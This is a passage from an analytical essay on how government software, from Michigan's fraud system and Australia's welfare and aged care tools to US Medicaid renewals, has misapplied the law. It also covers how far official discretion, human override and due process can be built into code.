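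The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the lower error rate in the second group may not be due to staff involvement. Staff did little to prevent errors from the faulty formula. In 72 percent of the second group's reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not cooperate. Some people whose findings were reversed may therefore have worked in weeks for which they claimed benefits, but the agency had accused them of fraud without knowing which weeks they had worked.

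Corrections could take months. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it accepted that he had been eligible all along and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money.

The litigation had mixed results. In early 2017 the state settled a federal suit by a union, a legal center and several claimants, as Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer identifies. In Bauserman's own suit, the state's Supreme Court held in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages for violating due process, in this case by taking property without proper notice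 or a hearing. In January 2024 another state court approved a $20 million settlement, an average of less than $7,000 each for about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the system had accused.

Claimants lost when they sued the agency's supervisors personally. The appeals court found that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). That test makes it hard to hold officials personally liable for a new kind of software error, because there may be no earlier case about a similar error.

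### An Australian cancellation rule after the law changed

The code behind Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework matched the law on cancellations when the system started in 2018. Under the framework, job seekers who miss enough "mutual obligations", such as appointments and job applications, without a valid reason enter the "Penalty Zone". The first failure there costs them one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

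An official at Services Australia, which delivers the payments, decides before any penalty whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official finds none and records the failure, the software applies the penalty. In 2018 the law said the government "must" cancel the payment at the third failure, so automatic cancellation matched the statute. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", so an official now had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even if the person had no reasonable excuse. One of the government's examples was a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

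In coded form, the two versions differ by one condition:

Before: if the person has failed persistently and has no reasonable excuse, then cancel.

After: if the person has failed persistently and has no reasonable excuse, **and an official has decided that cancellation is appropriate**, then cancel.

The programmers of the British Nationality Act had used the same device for decisions by the Secretary of State, so the new condition would have been easy to write, but nobody wrote it. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, found that officials kept recording failures and the software kept cancelling payments. The officials did not consider the new question, and the system had no step for doing so.

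The Ombudsman traces the mistake to the drafting of the amendment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wanted the law to fit existing practice better and did not expect the practice to change. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording. The lawyers did not design the amendment to support automatic decisions.

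Services Australia came close to finding the problem in April 2021, while the bill was still a draft. It asked the department for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". The two agencies met within days. Afterwards the department wrote that it understood there would be no impact on Services Australia, and Services Australia raised nothing further.

Routine checks missed the error for the same reason. The department tested its software against its own business rules, which staff had not updated, so the software could pass every test and still produce unlawful decisions. Services Australia had a process for finding decisions that legislation did not support, but that process also relied on the assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful.

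External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman accepts that the legal position may have been uncertain at first but thinks the department should have acted once it had the draft, rather than leaving job seekers to bear the risk while it waited.

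The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. Another 45 lost their payments automatically under a different section of the act after the July decision, which brings the total to 1,009. The figure of 9,642 in the trade press is a misreading of "964" followed by a footnote mark. Nobody has established how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. The cancellations were unlawful even for those who would have lost their payments anyway, because the law required an official to make that decision.

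The number is much smaller than Robodebt's, but the loss was severe for people who depended on the payment. A single job seeker's benefit was already below one estimate of the poverty line. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), about 641,000 people were subject to the framework's requirements each month in late 2024, and about 30 percent of them had a payment suspended during that quarter.

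Deloitte, a consulting firm, completed a review of the whole system for the department in June 2025. According to the Ombudsman's summary, Deloitte found the software increasingly unstable and could give no assurance about the integrity of its decisions. The software's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law. In April 2020, the department's technical staff had already found one fault, which had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long.

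Parliament had tried to guard against such problems. The act that changed "must" to "may" also ordered the head of the department to issue a framework of digital protections, covering matters such as fairness and human rights. More than three years later, she had not issued it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) reports that in August 2025, while cancellations were still on hold, both agencies accepted the Ombudsman's seven recommendations. One was to keep the cancellations on hold until the department had fixed the errors and could ensure that its systems complied with the law.

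### Medicaid renewals by household

Medicaid is the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes. States run it under federal rules and normally check once a year that each member still qualifies. They must first try to renew a person's coverage from data they already have, such as wage records. If the data are not enough, the state sends the person a form and may end their coverage if they do not return it.

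Federal rules require this automatic check for each person separately. This matters because children can usually qualify at a higher family income than adults. Suppose a state covers adults in families earning up to $2,900 a month and children in families earning up to $4,500. A mother of two gets a raise, and the state's wage data now show a family income of $3,600. The state should renew both children's coverage at once and send a form only about the mother.

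Software in many states instead checked whether it could renew everyone in the household. When it could not, according to KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding*, these states sent forms for the whole family and ended everyone's coverage if the forms did not come back. A mother who knows she now earns too much to qualify has little reason to fill in the form. If she doesn't, her children would lose their insurance even though the state already had the information to renew it.

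The GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says that most of the problems federal officials identified in early 2023 predated the pandemic and that federal oversight had missed them. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept people enrolled, and enrollment grew from 63.8 million in February 2020 to 86.2 million three years later. States could end coverage again from April 2023 and then had to check this much larger group, so the existing problems could harm more people.

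On August 30, 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, told every state to check its system. Three weeks later, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that 30 states had reported the fault and nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. The final figures were slightly lower, with GAO counting 29 states in breach, one of which fixed the problem before anyone lost coverage. About 420,000 people in the other 28 had lost coverage, and all were back in the program by January 2024.

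Illinois officials told GAO that they had not read the federal guidance as requiring a check on each individual. Their programmers had therefore correctly coded a wrong interpretation of the guidance. CMS found that other states also believed their systems complied.

The count of 29 depends on the states' own answers. Florida and Texas told CMS they already checked each person separately, according to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). But Texas renewed almost no one automatically, so those checks helped few people there. CMS later found that other system errors in Texas had cut off about 100,000 eligible people, some of whom had returned their forms.

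Some errors cost the government money. In California, a defect delayed the removal of about 175,000 people who should have left the program. They had no reason to complain, so an agency that waits for complaints will tend to hear only about code that is too strict.

### Spain's BOSCO and its secret source code

The other four errors came to light through lawsuits, audits, legal advice or official reviews. In Spain, a dispute about possible errors in a program called BOSCO became one about whether the public could see the program. BOSCO checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. According to the *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*, its task is to decide whether an applicant is a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer under the rules. Critics say configuration errors in the program affected thousands of vulnerable people.

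Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the responsible ministry for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council upheld part of its complaint in February 2019 but did not order the release of the code. At first, the courts also declined to order its release. The Tribunal Supremo's *ATS 14188/2024* (2024) describes the last of these judgments, which treated the code as protected by an intellectual property exception.

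Spain's Supreme Court reversed that result on September 11, 2025, in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). It weighed the interests on both sides and decided that the government should hand over the code. Civio (2025) stresses that the court treated access to public information as a constitutional right, which neither national security nor intellectual property can limit absolutely. Under the ruling, a government can still refuse in another case if it shows a serious enough risk.

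The judgment concerned access to the code, so it did not settle whether BOSCO applied the conditions wrongly. A refused applicant who can see only the result cannot tell a coding error from a mistake in the data or a correct refusal. An expert who has the code can compare each condition with the regulation.

A Spanish article, *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), argues that public algorithms function as regulations, because they determine decisions in advance, and should be just as open. The argument is most convincing for rule engines. Michigan's ten-day rule operated like a legal presumption of fraud, and if the agency had proposed it as a regulation, people could have objected before it took effect. The argument is weaker for programs that detect cheating, since a person who knows exactly what triggers an investigation may be able to avoid one.

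### What would have prevented the errors?

A language like Catala, which places each passage of law beside its code, would have been most useful for the Targeted Compliance Framework. When the amendment changed "must" to "may", a programmer updating the text would have seen a discretionary power next to a command to cancel. A language that distinguishes obligations from permissions, like the one in the Australian copyright experiment, could have made the conflict clearer still. But either language would have helped only if someone had opened the file, and both agencies believed that the amendment required no changes.

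Better notation could also have made the reversed burden of proof more visible. MiDAS treated a missing reply as proof of intent, much as the faulty version of the rule on abandoned babies treated unknown parents as unqualified ones. A language could require programmers to mark each condition as proved, disproved or unknown, and to state what happens when it is unknown. Michigan's programmers would then have had to write "unknown: find fraud". A lawyer reading the code would surely have questioned that line, although the language would have accepted it.

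A formal language can also check units. It could block comparisons between a yearly income and a fortnightly limit, or between a household's result and an individual's right, until the programmer states how to convert one into the other. Robodebt's designers could have passed this check with the conversion they already had, dividing by 26. Illinois would have declared the household as its unit, in line with its reading of the guidance.

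Illinois needed a legal answer, which CMS could have given years earlier by publishing a few test families with the correct result for each. The family in which the mother got a raise would alone have exposed the household error in any state that tested it. Australia's department also had plenty of tests, but it took the expected results from its own outdated rules.

Michigan could have found its problem in the first month, before it sent most of the bills, by checking a small random sample of the computer's findings. If 93 percent of the findings were wrong, a reviewer who checked 20 would have found about 19 errors on average.

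Testing and legal advice would not have been enough to stop Robodebt, because the people in charge were warned and continued. Publishing the code might not have stopped it either. In 2017 Whiteford worked out from the outside what the scheme was doing, but the debts kept going out for two more years, until the case reached the Federal Court.

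## Can official discretion be encoded?

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that benefits in Australia had been cancelled unlawfully. One more condition, requiring the software to wait for an official, would have prevented this. The official would still have had to consider each case, because a constraint can test whether an outcome is allowed but not whether anyone has considered the case.

Suppose a housing agency has the power to waive debts for hardship, and its programmers code that power as "waive if household income is below $30,000". A woman who earns $30,400 writes that she is paying for her son's medical treatment, and the program collects anyway. Collecting is a permitted outcome, but the decision can still be unlawful because nobody considered her letter. Raising the threshold to $31,000 would help her but not the next person with an unusual problem.

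### The rule against fettering discretion

Common-law courts say that officials who apply a policy as a fixed rule, without considering what the applicant says, have "fettered" their discretion. A leading British case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (House of Lords, 1970). The statute provided that the ministry "may" pay grants toward new industrial equipment, and the ministry refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, challenged the refusal and lost. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with a great many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it will still listen to "anyone with something new to say". The ministry had heard the company's arguments before refusing.

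A coded policy is therefore not unlawful in itself. The housing agency can let a program apply the $30,000 threshold to ordinary cases if people can raise circumstances the threshold misses and an official has the power to depart from it. The agency would fetter its discretion if its web form had no space for the woman's letter, or if the official's screen had no option to waive the threshold.

Australia's High Court considered a stricter policy in *Green v Daniels* (1977). To receive unemployment benefits, the Act required a person to be out of work, willing to work and taking reasonable steps to find a job. The department's instructions treated school leavers as ineligible until the summer holidays ended. Justice Stephen accepted that a large department needs guidance so that its staff decide cases consistently, but held that this instruction had replaced the Act's test. Officials had to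 consider whether the applicant, a Tasmanian school leaver, met that test herself.

An action rule could block both "waive" and "collect" until the file shows that an official has considered hardship. That entry would be weaker evidence than New York's warrant flag, which records whether a warrant exists, because an official who clears 200 files a day can tick "considered" on every one without reading any letters.

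A related question is whether a computer's output counts as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official entered details into a template, and the system produced a letter that seemed to excuse a taxpayer from interest if he paid about $839,000 by a set date. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. Two of the three appeal judges held that there was no decision to excuse him, because a decision ordinarily requires someone to reach a conclusion, and the official had not reached one. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the law had to adapt to automated decisions. The majority's view allowed the tax office to demand the interest despite the letter, but it also means that an agency can't assume a program has exercised a discretion that the statute gives to a person.

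### Germany's statutory bar

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automatic decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion is the authority's freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of judgment is its room to assess whether a vague condition is met, for example whether a candidate is suited to a post. A program could issue a fixed fee notice on its own if a law permitted it, but it could not decide whether to order the demolition of a building put up without a permit.

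The bar covers only full automation, so it does not apply when an official signs whatever the program suggests. It is also an ordinary statute, so other federal laws can depart from it. Germany's tax and social security codes have their own provisions on automatic decisions. These do not expressly exclude discretion, but they require an official to handle any case that gives reason for individual treatment. That requirement works only if a person or program notices the reason.

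Section 35a also gives a legislature that wants automation a reason to change "may" to "must". The code would then match the law, but a person with an unusual problem would lose the right to have an official consider it.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia removed discretion in this way from home care for older people. Its Support at Home program pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with showering. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Software then assigns one of eight ongoing funding levels, worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year, or finds the person ineligible. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the software as a rules-based algorithm, so it is a rule engine, not an optimizer.

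The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, describes how the classification works. The program first assesses what the person can physically and mentally do, then how far existing help meets their needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

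The department ran a three-month trial from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. The firm assessed whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding assessments, but did not review the model itself. It advised that such systems should run for a period without affecting anyone's funding. It said that whether this system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was "out of scope".

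The firm also found that assessors had hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. Fewer than 3 percent of participants completed the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. The trial therefore collected less data on some conditions than a reader might expect from the total of 22,002.

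The new Aged Care Act took effect on November 1, 2025. Section 78 requires officials called assessment delegates to classify people by the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe, and section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules sets the criteria for each level. Department officials concluded that these provisions did not allow any ongoing home support level other than the one the program produced, and they telephoned assessment organizations just before the Act took effect to tell them.

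Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that earlier guidance had promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the tool went live. The papers show that the override function stayed in the software. Assessors could still use it to recommend short-term programs, such as end-of-life care, or a move to a residential home, but not to change level 3 to level 4. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with assessment organizations as part of managing their contracts.

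The rule against fettering gives an older person little help here, because it protects only existing discretion, and assessors no longer had any over the level. An assessor who accepted the program's level was following the law. It is less clear how much of the result the law had fixed. In October 2025 an official wrote that the rules spelled out the first two layers of the algorithm but not the regression equations behind the compounding factors. Assessors were therefore legally bound to a result that nobody could work out from the written law alone.

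### Complaints, reviews and the Ombudsman

Assessors still decide what to enter, and the department says this is where they use their clinical judgment. Recording that a woman can shower alone, for example, affects her funding. But an assessor who thinks the final level is wrong can change it only by changing the answers, which tempts assessors to describe people as more disabled than they are.

The most specific criticism concerns dementia. *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission by the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who oversees the system, argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical ability at the start. Someone with dementia may be able to wash and dress but need supervision to do so safely. The program can treat that person as independent and steer them toward a low level of support before it considers cognition. An experienced assessor would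 see the danger during the visit. The submission relies on media coverage and accounts from across the sector, so it does not show how common the error is. An expert commentary in Aged Care Insite adds that the tool combines 11 separately validated tests, whose errors compound. It also says that no studies show how well the combined result predicts the services people need.

People can ask the department to reconsider a classification within 28 days. Liao reports 989 requests for review after November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalized 606. Of these, it affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, people withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The other 65 are unexplained.

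The department changed 59 percent of the 224 decisions that it either affirmed or changed. This high proportion isn't the algorithm's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to request a review, and a level can also change when an assessor has recorded something wrongly. If the same rules bind the reviewer, a review will more readily correct a wrong answer than fix a formula that mishandles a right one.

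Politicians from several parties took up the complaints. On July 2, 2026, the Senate passed an opposition bill that would let qualified assessors vary the tool's result. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the result was wrong. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the governing Labor party opposed the bill and that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised his own mechanism the same day. That mechanism would let assessment organizations refer a case to the department head if the tool had missed a person's needs. The Inspector-General considered this well short of an override and asked for a real one by the end of the year. The bill then stalled, and Labor moved to shut down debate on it,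 according to Aged Care Insite (2026).

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarizes the Ombudsman's report of October 26, 2026, which found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate. The department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry. One covered review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms, and the other covered a body to audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", but a department official had written a year earlier that it was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. Both descriptions are fair, because people who had the equations could inspect them, but the department published information about the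 algorithm only on October 6, 2026.

The Ombudsman did not test how accurate the clinical results were. The department defended its preparation by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Data from many assessments can help set the levels, but it can't show what happens when nobody is allowed to correct a result.

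### The case for consistency

The department mainly argues that people with similar needs should receive similar funding. If assessors could freely override funding levels, two women with the same abilities and help at home could receive different levels because one had a more generous assessor. Money is also limited. About 100,000 people were waiting for an ongoing place on March 31, 2026, so if assessors mostly used overrides to raise levels, others might wait longer unless the budget grew.

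This is a serious argument for a common scale, but it assumes that the scale measures the needs that matter. If the program underrates dementia, it makes the same error for everyone with dementia. Consistency between assessors is also little evidence that the overall level of funding is right, and the commentary in Aged Care Insite warns that the algorithm may systematically give less than experts would.

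The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision for a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower route for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. In an interim report in late November, a Senate committee went further than the government and called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the tool, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

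### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) narrowed a discretion that the statute had left in place by changing a scoring tool. ICE uses the tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, when it arrests someone for possible deportation. The tool rates the person's risk of absconding and danger to the public, then makes a recommendation to an officer. For many of these people, the law says the government "may" detain them or "may" release them on bond or other conditions while their case continues. In 2017 ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. The tool could still recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

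Civil liberties lawyers who sued over detention by ICE's New York office calculated that the office had released about 47 percent of people it rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3 percent from then until September 2019. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove an unlawful policy of refusing release to almost everyone, and ordered the office to consider each person individually.

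The edited tool was too restrictive, but officers could still formally choose release, so the edit alone may not explain the fall in releases. The government had also adopted a much harsher detention policy in 2017, which officers may have followed regardless of what the tool showed. Detaining any one of these people could still have been lawful if an officer had considered the case and chosen detention.

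The New York detainees could go to court because the statute still used the word "may". Older Australians who object to the lack of an override have to persuade Parliament to change the law instead.

### How well people use an override

There is good evidence that people use overrides badly, even though an override seems the natural remedy for both systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They may defer to a wrong result or override a right one, and they struggle to tell the two apart. Green argues that such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who was supposed to catch its errors.

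Some of the evidence comes from an experiment that Green ran with Yiling Chen, *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked 554 people online to predict how risky criminal defendants were, and showed some of them an algorithm's predictions. Those who saw the predictions were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. They also tended to adjust its predictions upward for Black defendants and downward for white ones. The participants were not trained officials, which limits what the experiment can show about judges or nurses.

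Later research on real decisions is more mixed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. But in a randomized trial in Wisconsin, described in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that a risk score did not make a judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate.

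The best evidence that staff can catch faulty results comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault produced some wrong risk scores at the child welfare hotline. Staff used the scores to help decide which reports to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had the caller's account and other records, so they did not depend on the score alone.

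These results fit an argument by the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he imagined a formula that predicts well whether a man will go to the cinema on a given night. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, but Meehl also warned that people too often think they have found such an exception. An override helps when the official knows an important fact that the program lacks, but tends to do harm when the official is only weighing the same facts differently.

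Limiting the grounds on which assessors may override a program can reduce errors, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a program assigns the wrong care level to 50 of 1,000 people. If assessors may change any result, they might change 150, correcting 30 errors but introducing 120, which leaves 140 errors. If they may change a result only because of a recorded fact that the program doesn't use, they might change 25, correcting 20 errors and introducing 5, which leaves 35. Pennsylvania's prison staff sometimes departed from their optimizer for such reasons.

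This supports an override in exceptional cases more than a general power to rescore people, but Australia's planned route may not be enough. The assessor in the person's home is usually the one who learns the missing fact, and going through the head of the department adds a step for people whose condition may be getting worse quickly. The government had already announced a separate pathway for motor neurone disease in June 2026, after the tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of these cases. A rule that let assessors raise a person's level at once, with written reasons and a later check by the department, would deal with such cases sooner and still let the department identify assessors who are too generous.

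The studies of bail and child welfare also measure only part of what discretion is for, because they compare decisions with a later outcome, such as whether a defendant returned to court. No later outcome can show whether an official was right to waive a debt because a woman's son is ill. Lord Reid's test requires the agency to listen to her, even if its formula would produce better decisions on average.

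## Can due process be a constraint?

Much of due process concerns order and timing, such as giving notice before a benefit ends, holding a hearing for anyone who asks for one, and ruling within a fixed number of days. Code can handle these duties as easily as New York's rule that a warrant must come before a levy. But courts also ask whether a notice told people enough to respond and whether a hearing could have changed the result, and code cannot settle those questions. Agencies in Idaho and Tennessee lost lawsuits over such questions, and a Houston school district settled one. Idaho and Houston relied on statistical formulas and Tennessee on a rule engine; none of the three used an optimizer.

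### Notice and a hearing before benefits end

The leading US case is *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1970. New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it stopped their payments. They could object in writing, but could not appear in person until the money had stopped. The Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before stopping payments, because a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited. Recipients were entitled to timely notice with detailed reasons, to speak at the hearing, to question witnesses against them, and to bring a lawyer if they had one. An impartial official had to decide the case on the evidence from the hearing and state the reasons.

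A programmer could write the required order as an action rule:

end the benefit only if the agency sent notice at least n days ago, **and** either the person did not ask for a hearing in time or a hearing officer has ruled for the agency

Here n is the notice period that the law sets. The rule is a hard constraint on each case, and a program can test it against dates and entries in the file. The other duties divide into a part that code can test and a part that someone has to judge:

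| Duty | What code can test | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency sent a letter n days ago | Whether the letter was likely to reach and inform the person |
| Reasons | The letter contains an explanation | Whether the person can tell what to dispute |
| Legal basis | The letter cites a provision | Whether that provision supports the decision |
| Access to evidence | The agency sent the case file | Whether the file includes what decided the case |
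| Hearing | A hearing took place before the benefit ended | Whether the person had a real chance to change the result |
| Impartiality | A different official heard the appeal | Whether that official had an open mind |
| Deadline | The ruling came within 90 days | Whether a late request has a good excuse |

A program that tests only the middle column will be too permissive. An optimizer that could choose the wording of letters to save money would make this worse, because a confusing letter that discourages appeals would score well.

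An agency can turn some entries in the last column into tests. For example, it might show a draft letter to 200 recipients, ask them why the benefit is ending and how to appeal, and reject the draft unless at least 180 answer correctly. That would catch many bad letters, but it is an average constraint, so a letter could pass even if a person with a brain injury could not understand it.

### The balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

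Due process does not always require a hearing before the government stops a benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge had lost his federal disability payments after officials reviewed his medical reports and let him reply in writing. The Supreme Court held that a full hearing afterwards was enough. Disability payments, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and the Court thought written medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for a decision.

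The Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due. A judge considers what the person stands to lose, then the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and finally the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. Written as arithmetic, the test would require a safeguard when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the chance of a wrongful loss without the safeguard, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the harm that a wrongful loss causes, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case.

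Suppose 8 percent of an agency's benefit terminations are wrong. A short hearing before each termination would cut this to 5 percent and cost $100 per case. If a wrongful termination does $4,000 of harm, the hearing is worth 0.03 × 4,000 = $120 per case, so the agency must hold it. If the harm is only $3,000, the hearing is worth $90 and the agency may skip it. Whether the hearing is required therefore depends on the dollar value someone assigns to harms such as a family's missed rent or untreated illness.

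The result also depends on whom the calculation covers. Suppose the harm is still $4,000 per error, and 500 of the 10,000 people have serious cognitive disabilities. Hearings would prevent 100 errors among them and 200 among the other 9,500. A hearing is then worth $800 per person in the smaller group but only about $84 per person in the larger one. When the formula is applied to each group separately, it requires hearings only for the 500 people with disabilities, rather than for all 10,000.

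The *Mathews* Court faced a similar problem, because officials had reversed their decisions at a rate of either 58.6 percent or 3.3 percent, depending on which cases one counted. The Court warned that such statistics rarely show whether a procedure is fair. It said that procedures should suit typical cases, which leaves a judge to decide which cases are typical. However a judge weighs the interests in the test, a person must still get some kind of hearing before the loss becomes final.

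Judges usually weigh the factors in words. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho considered whether the state had to define "health and safety", the test for raising a disabled person's care budget on appeal. Judge B. Lynn Winmill wrote that nobody disputed the importance of the benefits, that unclear standards created a high risk of error, and that clear ones would speed up hearings, offsetting the cost of writing them. He ordered the state to write the standards without assigning numbers to any of these factors.

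Once a court has balanced the interests for a type of case, an agency can code the result as a hard constraint. It should not have the program do the balancing case by case, because that would work like the $500 penalty for skipping notice, and the program would deny hearings to people whose claims were small.

### How Idaho explained its budget cuts

The Idaho case involved about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community instead of an institution. Each year an assessor interviewed each person and entered the answers into a form, and software calculated how much the state would spend on that person's care. For one plaintiff, the 2011–12 calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments.

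When participants' budgets fell, the state sent notices that did not explain why. *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants, quotes Winmill's objection that one notice gave "nothing more than the general explanation that several factors may have affected" a budget. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the order stopping the cuts for everyone in the program.

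The state's third draft came closer. It had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. Winmill found this was enough if, for example, she had watched a man dress himself and wrote that down. But if she had relied on someone else's account, she could tick the same box without explaining why, and the man would not know what to challenge. Winmill suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a required explanation for the second.

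Software can enforce that suggestion by blocking a notice from printing while the explanation is blank. But it would still accept "confirmed by records", which gives the man almost no information.

The formula had problems too. The state started with 3,512 records, but its statistical software could use only 733 because so many were wrong or incomplete. One record listed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little money. The state answered that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but Winmill replied that hundreds of people could still have inadequate budgets. When the state still let staff reconsider budgets, 62 percent of those reconsidered went up. As with Australia's aged care reviews, that figure may overstate the tool's error rate, but the state had never checked how many budgets were too low.

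Winmill held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process. He ordered the state to improve the tool, test it regularly, and find a competent person to help each participant before confirming a cut. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state still had no fair replacement years later, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

### Tennessee's automatic notices

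In 2019, Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, introduced a rule engine that determined whether people qualified and assembled their notices from if-then statements. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee examined those notices in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024). Each one included the statement, "Before we made our decision we looked at you for different kinds of coverage." This was untrue for some disabled people, because the system did not reliably load the data showing that they belonged in certain categories.

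Michael Hill was one of them. The program put him in the wrong category, found his income too high for it and moved to end his coverage. His sister read the standard sentence and believed that TennCare had considered the category he qualified for. The state argued that the software was designed to test every category and that bad data and staff errors had caused the mistakes. The court held that the mistakes were TennCare's own and found the notices misleading.

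A notice under this law must give a detailed statement of what the agency intends to do, the reason, the specific legal provision, and the right to appeal. Until December 2022, TennCare's termination notices met the third requirement in form only, by citing a 95-page chapter that contained all its eligibility rules. More than 179,000 people received one of these notices. A test for a missing citation would have passed every letter. Officials knew they had to cite a specific provision but gave other software changes priority for more than three years.

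DiJuana Davis's case shows how incorrect data can make a constraint on notice fail. When TennCare moved its records to the new system, it merged her family with another that had the same case number. The program sent its requests for information to the wrong address, received no answer, and ended coverage for Davis and her five children. She missed an operation that TennCare had already approved. A rule that required a letter before termination would have been satisfied, because there was one in the file.

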